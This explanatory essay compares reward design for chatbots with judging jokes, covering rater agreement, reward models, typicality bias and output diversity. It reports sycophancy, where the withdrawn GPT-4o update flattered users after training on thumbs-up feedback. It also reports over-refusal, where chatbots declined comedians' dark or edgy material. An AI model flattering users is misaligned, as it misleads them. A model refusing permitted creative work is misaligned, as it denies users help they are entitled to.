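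OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which are meant to reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and, separately, whether users like them. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' feedback can also favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI doesn't report a test that removed only the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much that data contributed to the flattery.

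User approval also helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so they can easily miss a fault that people enjoy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

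A check that didn't depend on approval could have exposed the fault. For example, a tester can tell the model something false, or propose a reckless plan, and see whether it agrees. The test has a right answer even if every user would prefer the model to agree. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. We couldn't design a similar test to show that an audience was wrong to enjoy a joke.

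User feedback was still useful in this case, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched in the two days before it acted. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The same problem can affect jokes, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's first pun may not enjoy the tenth.

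### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model without relying on people's approval. A program compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code on test cases, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the question is 17 × 24, an answer of 408 earns 1 and an answer of 398 earns 0, however appealing the explanation. These checks can miss faults, since code can pass the supplied tests and fail on other inputs, and a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. But a developer who finds such a gap can add more tests without asking people what they like.

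Having a known answer also helps judges agree. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) compared how people and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, marked solutions to math problems as right or wrong. The people worked from a reference answer, and their marks matched the model's on 91% to 95% of solutions across three sets of problems.

A program can check some things about a joke, such as whether it contains two required words or stays under 20 words. Such checks can reject entries that break a contest's rules, but a model trained only on them would learn to write short sentences containing the required words, whether or not they were funny. The caption-judging models from Koç University received a reward for matching a known answer, but that answer was a past choice by editors or voters, so the reward measured agreement with people.

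The kind of reward also affects how far a developer can usefully train a model. If a program checks answers reliably, it can still do so after training has changed the model a lot. But a reward model's scores can stop reflecting quality as the writing changes, which is probably why RLHF on New Yorker votes raised the reward but made the captions worse.

### How often raters agree

Ratings of chatbot answers are noisy too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, measured how often OpenAI's hired raters agreed about which output was better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared Anthropic researchers' choices with those of the crowd workers who supplied the training data. *HREF* (2024) collected four people's preferences for each pair of answers across 11 types of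 task. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking about helpfulness and safety separately with asking for a single overall preference.

The last column of the table adjusts for chance, assuming two options and no ties. For example, 72.6% is 22.6 points above chance out of a possible 50, which gives 0.45.

| Raters and question | Agreement | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, raters who supplied the training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
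| InstructGPT, a separate group of raters | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, researchers and crowd workers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| *HREF*, average of 11 task types | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23 |

Agreement was lower on how funny jokes and tweets were, at 0.12 for HaHackathon and 0.16 for an earlier set of tweets. But those raters scored one text at a time on a scale, which is a different task from choosing between two answers. The closest match is the three-person check of HumorGen's judge. All three people agreed on 19 of 60 pairs, so two people agreed about 54% of the time on average, or 0.09 after the adjustment. That sample is small, and many of its pairs were close. Raters therefore probably agree more about helpful answers than about jokes, but these numbers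 aren't enough to tell how much more.

Developers can also raise agreement about helpfulness by telling raters what to value. Anthropic told its crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. In *Safe RLHF*, asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement by 5 to 7 points, presumably because raters no longer had to weigh one against the other. Developers can ask voters to ignore a joke's spelling or author, but they can't make voters find it funny by telling them to.

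Reward models for helpfulness also seem to transfer better between raters. OpenAI divided its InstructGPT raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. The accuracy of the joke judge that Tikhonov and Ivanov trained on Reddit votes fell from 83% on Reddit to 52% on paid raters.

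That comparison exaggerates the difference. OpenAI's raters all followed the same instructions and judged the same kind of output, while both the jokes and the audience changed. A fairer test would randomly divide one joke site's voters into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth. I expect only a small drop in accuracy there too, because random groups of the same site's users should have similar tastes on average.

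### Writing matched for correctness and length

A reward model trained on general preferences may learn mostly to spot errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and humor. Language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained raters then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three raters preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths did not differ too much.

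They tested three kinds of judge: ordinary reward models, which output only a score, reward models that write out their reasoning first, and LLM judges. The table averages the ranking accuracy of the judges of each kind:

| Judges | English | Chinese | English humor | Chinese humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ordinary reward models | 52.3% | 53.1% | 56.8% | 49.3% |
| 3 reward models that reason first | 67.0% | 62.1% | 62.1% | 59.9% |
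| 14 LLM judges | 55.5% | 52.0% | 48.9% | 45.3% |

The ordinary reward models scored close to chance, but Ying and colleagues report that reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a test that emphasizes factual errors, safety violations and failures to follow instructions. The humor pairs come mostly from internet subcultures such as gaming and fan fiction, so the last two columns may be weak evidence about captions or one-liners.

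The paper's abstract reports 81.8% accuracy for the reward models that reason first, but that is the best model's English score, and the other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, especially since OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored only 48.1% in English as an LLM judge. Two of the ordinary reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error, but leaving one of them out raises the English average only to 54.2%. The length matching was also loose, since the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

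Reward models may still be able to learn what people like in creative writing, despite these low scores. LitBench's reward model reached 78% on Reddit stories after training on votes from the same forum, while the models tested here were trained on other kinds of preferences. The raters also followed a guide that marked down predictable writing, which ordinary readers may like more. Training an ordinary reward model on some of these pairs and testing it on the rest would show whether the design or the training data is at fault.

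### Jokes wear out

A chatbot should give the same answer to everyone who asks for the capital of Australia, but a joke loses most of its effect once the listener has heard it. A vote on a single joke can't show whether the model repeats itself, because the voter doesn't know how often the model has told that joke to other people. A reward model that scores each joke alone can't detect repetition either, so a writing model can earn a high reward every time with the same joke.

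Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT about a thousand times for a joke, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. Just 25 jokes made up over 90% of the output, and all 25 could be found on the internet. The top four made up about half of the output, and the most common, told 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field." At those rates, someone who asked five separate times would have a slightly better than even chance of hearing a joke repeated. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and current models are far more capable.

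Preference data may be one cause of such repetition. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a "typicality bias", meaning that they favor familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They describe the reward that people's choices teach as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text)

The probability comes from a base model, which is a language model before any training on instructions or preferences. If α is above 0, typical text scores higher than it otherwise would. To estimate α, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that had the same prompt and the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of about 0.07.

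RLHF can turn a small bias into a large one. In theory, fully optimized training raises each text's original probability to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose two jokes are equally funny and the base model writes the first twice as often as the second. With a hypothetical α of 0.4 and β of 0.1, the power is 5, so the trained model writes the first joke 32 times as often. The measured α can't be used directly in this formula because the researchers averaged the log probability over the words in each text, while the formula uses the total for the whole text. More votes wouldn't remove the bias, because they would only measure the biased preference more precisely.

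This evidence comes from chatbot answers, and people may want more surprise from a joke. Clear answers also tend to be more predictable, so some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity. DPO on the New Yorker votes made captions more varied, so training on preferences doesn't always narrow the output. Researchers could estimate α for jokes directly by checking whether New Yorker readers gave higher ratings to captions to which a base model assigns higher probability.

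### Ways to get more variety

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* requires no training. The user asks the model for five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each, instead of asking for one. The paper tests this on 100 joke topics from a Reddit forum, with 30 jokes per topic, and scores variety from 0 to 100 by how much the jokes differ in meaning. Asking for one joke at a time scored 30.0, a plain list of five scored 58.8, and five with probabilities scored 62.5.

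Most of the gain therefore came from asking for several jokes at once. Human raters saw the same pattern when they scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs scored 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a plain list and 3.01 when it wrote a list with probabilities. The human raters judged only variety, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, so the test doesn't show that an audience would find the extra jokes funny.

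A more common way to get variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance, but this may not be enough. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when several options should have been equally likely, models gave the same one in more than 94% of attempts. In some cases, the log-probability gap between options exceeded 14 nats, which makes one option over a million times as likely as the other. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve that gap, but one option would still be about 1,100 times as likely as the other.

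Other remedies change how the model reasons or what it is trained on. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that having a model reason in a mix of languages makes its answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are too varied for a given dataset and others not varied enough, and that fine-tuning can bring both closer to the target. This matters for jokes because even random text is varied, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean better jokes.

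### Whether different models give the same answers

Switching to another chatbot may not bring much variety either. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared their embeddings. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

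Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study compared these figures only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Answers to the same request share a topic and a style even when their ideas differ, as when one metaphor describes time as a river and another describes it as a thief. Pairs like this had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for shared topic and style.

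Neither study has a human comparison, which matters because people have long compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also tested five new wordings of the request, such as telling the model it was a poet who avoided clichés. With the strongest wording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance.

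Jiang and colleagues also collected judgments from 25 people on each item, which most preference training lacks. They gathered 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 choices between two answers. Reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed, or when the answers were about equally good. The researchers conclude that these models miss the variety of people's preferences.

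Part of that drop would happen even with a perfect judge. Suppose the true average ratings of a set of answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, and estimating each average from 25 people's ratings adds an error of 0.2. A judge that predicted every true average exactly would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the measured averages. If we keep only answers of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of the true averages falls to 0.2, the same judge's correlation drops to about 0.71. A developer can still use the individual ratings to train a model to predict how much people disagree, as with divided votes on jokes.

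### Harmlessness and bland comedy

Developers commonly train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, which can conflict with what comedians want. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) ran workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI. Each spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. One described the output as "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist." The comedians gave the tools an average of 54.6 out of 100 for creative support, on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

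Many of the comedians found the tools useful for structure or a first draft but wrote the funny parts themselves. One comedian's chatbot declined to write a comic monologue about Asian women but wrote one from the perspective of a white man. Another comedian said that a chatbot stopped helping with dark material because it seemed to treat the material as a sign of suicide risk. Mirowski and colleagues argue that one set of values for everyone can't suit the local tastes that comedy depends on. They propose training models on feedback from particular communities, which resembles training a reward model on one audience's votes.

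The refusals show that safety measures prevented some comedy. The evidence that those measures also made jokes bland is weaker, because the study didn't test the same model without safety training. Typicality bias, weak models or the lack of information about the comedian's audience could also have made the jokes bland. The comedians were interested in AI, which probably made them more favorable to it than most comedians, and they used models from 2023. A more direct test would have audiences rate jokes from one model before and after harmlessness training, without knowing which version wrote each joke.

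A newer survey of stand-up comedians, reported in *Refusal is Not Safety!* (2026), found that 31.4% of those who used AI had met a safety refusal. Those who had were more eager than other users to increase their use of AI. The paper suggests that refusals don't discourage comedians and that performers may struggle to recognize unsafe material. A simpler explanation is that heavy users submit more material, so they meet more refusals and also plan to use AI more. The survey shows that refusals were still common, but it doesn't measure whether safety training makes jokes less funny.

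### A difference of degree

One objection to this contrast is that most chatbot requests involve both facts and taste. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT asked the model to write something, and one example in the paper is "Write a story about a wise frog". Approval of that story, like approval of a joke, is not evidence about an outside fact. OpenAI also conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that "a single default can't capture every preference."

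Rater agreement gives the objection some support. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two people judged each of 119 pairs of chatbot answers. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but only 72% on which of two answers was better, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Taste may matter more once both answers are good enough. However, if most of the answers were acceptable, the raters would often have agreed on acceptability by chance, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

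Judging a joke also involves facts, which is why correcting the descriptions of the cartoons slightly improved GPT-4o's choices. A reader who has never heard of the Kyoto bonfires may give the oogiri answer about them a low rating, then laugh once someone explains it. A vote on a joke can therefore be mistaken in much the same way as a vote on a factual answer, because the voter may lack information that would change their reaction.

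The distinction is therefore more useful when applied to the parts of a judgment than to whole tasks. If new information about the world would change a rater's mind, a developer should check that information separately. For a caption, this means checking what the drawing shows and whether the wordplay works. Only informed readers' reactions can show whether they enjoy the caption. Developers can judge a chatbot's answer in the same way, checking its accuracy separately from whether people like its tone.

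The role of a vote also depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is to amuse New Yorker readers, their ratings come close to measuring success, but if it is to write captions the magazine's editors would print, the same ratings are only evidence of what the editors would choose. Crowd workers preferred Claude's captions to the best human ones far more often than the former New Yorker cartoon editor did, so a developer who relied on crowd votes to satisfy that editor would have been badly misled, however many people voted.
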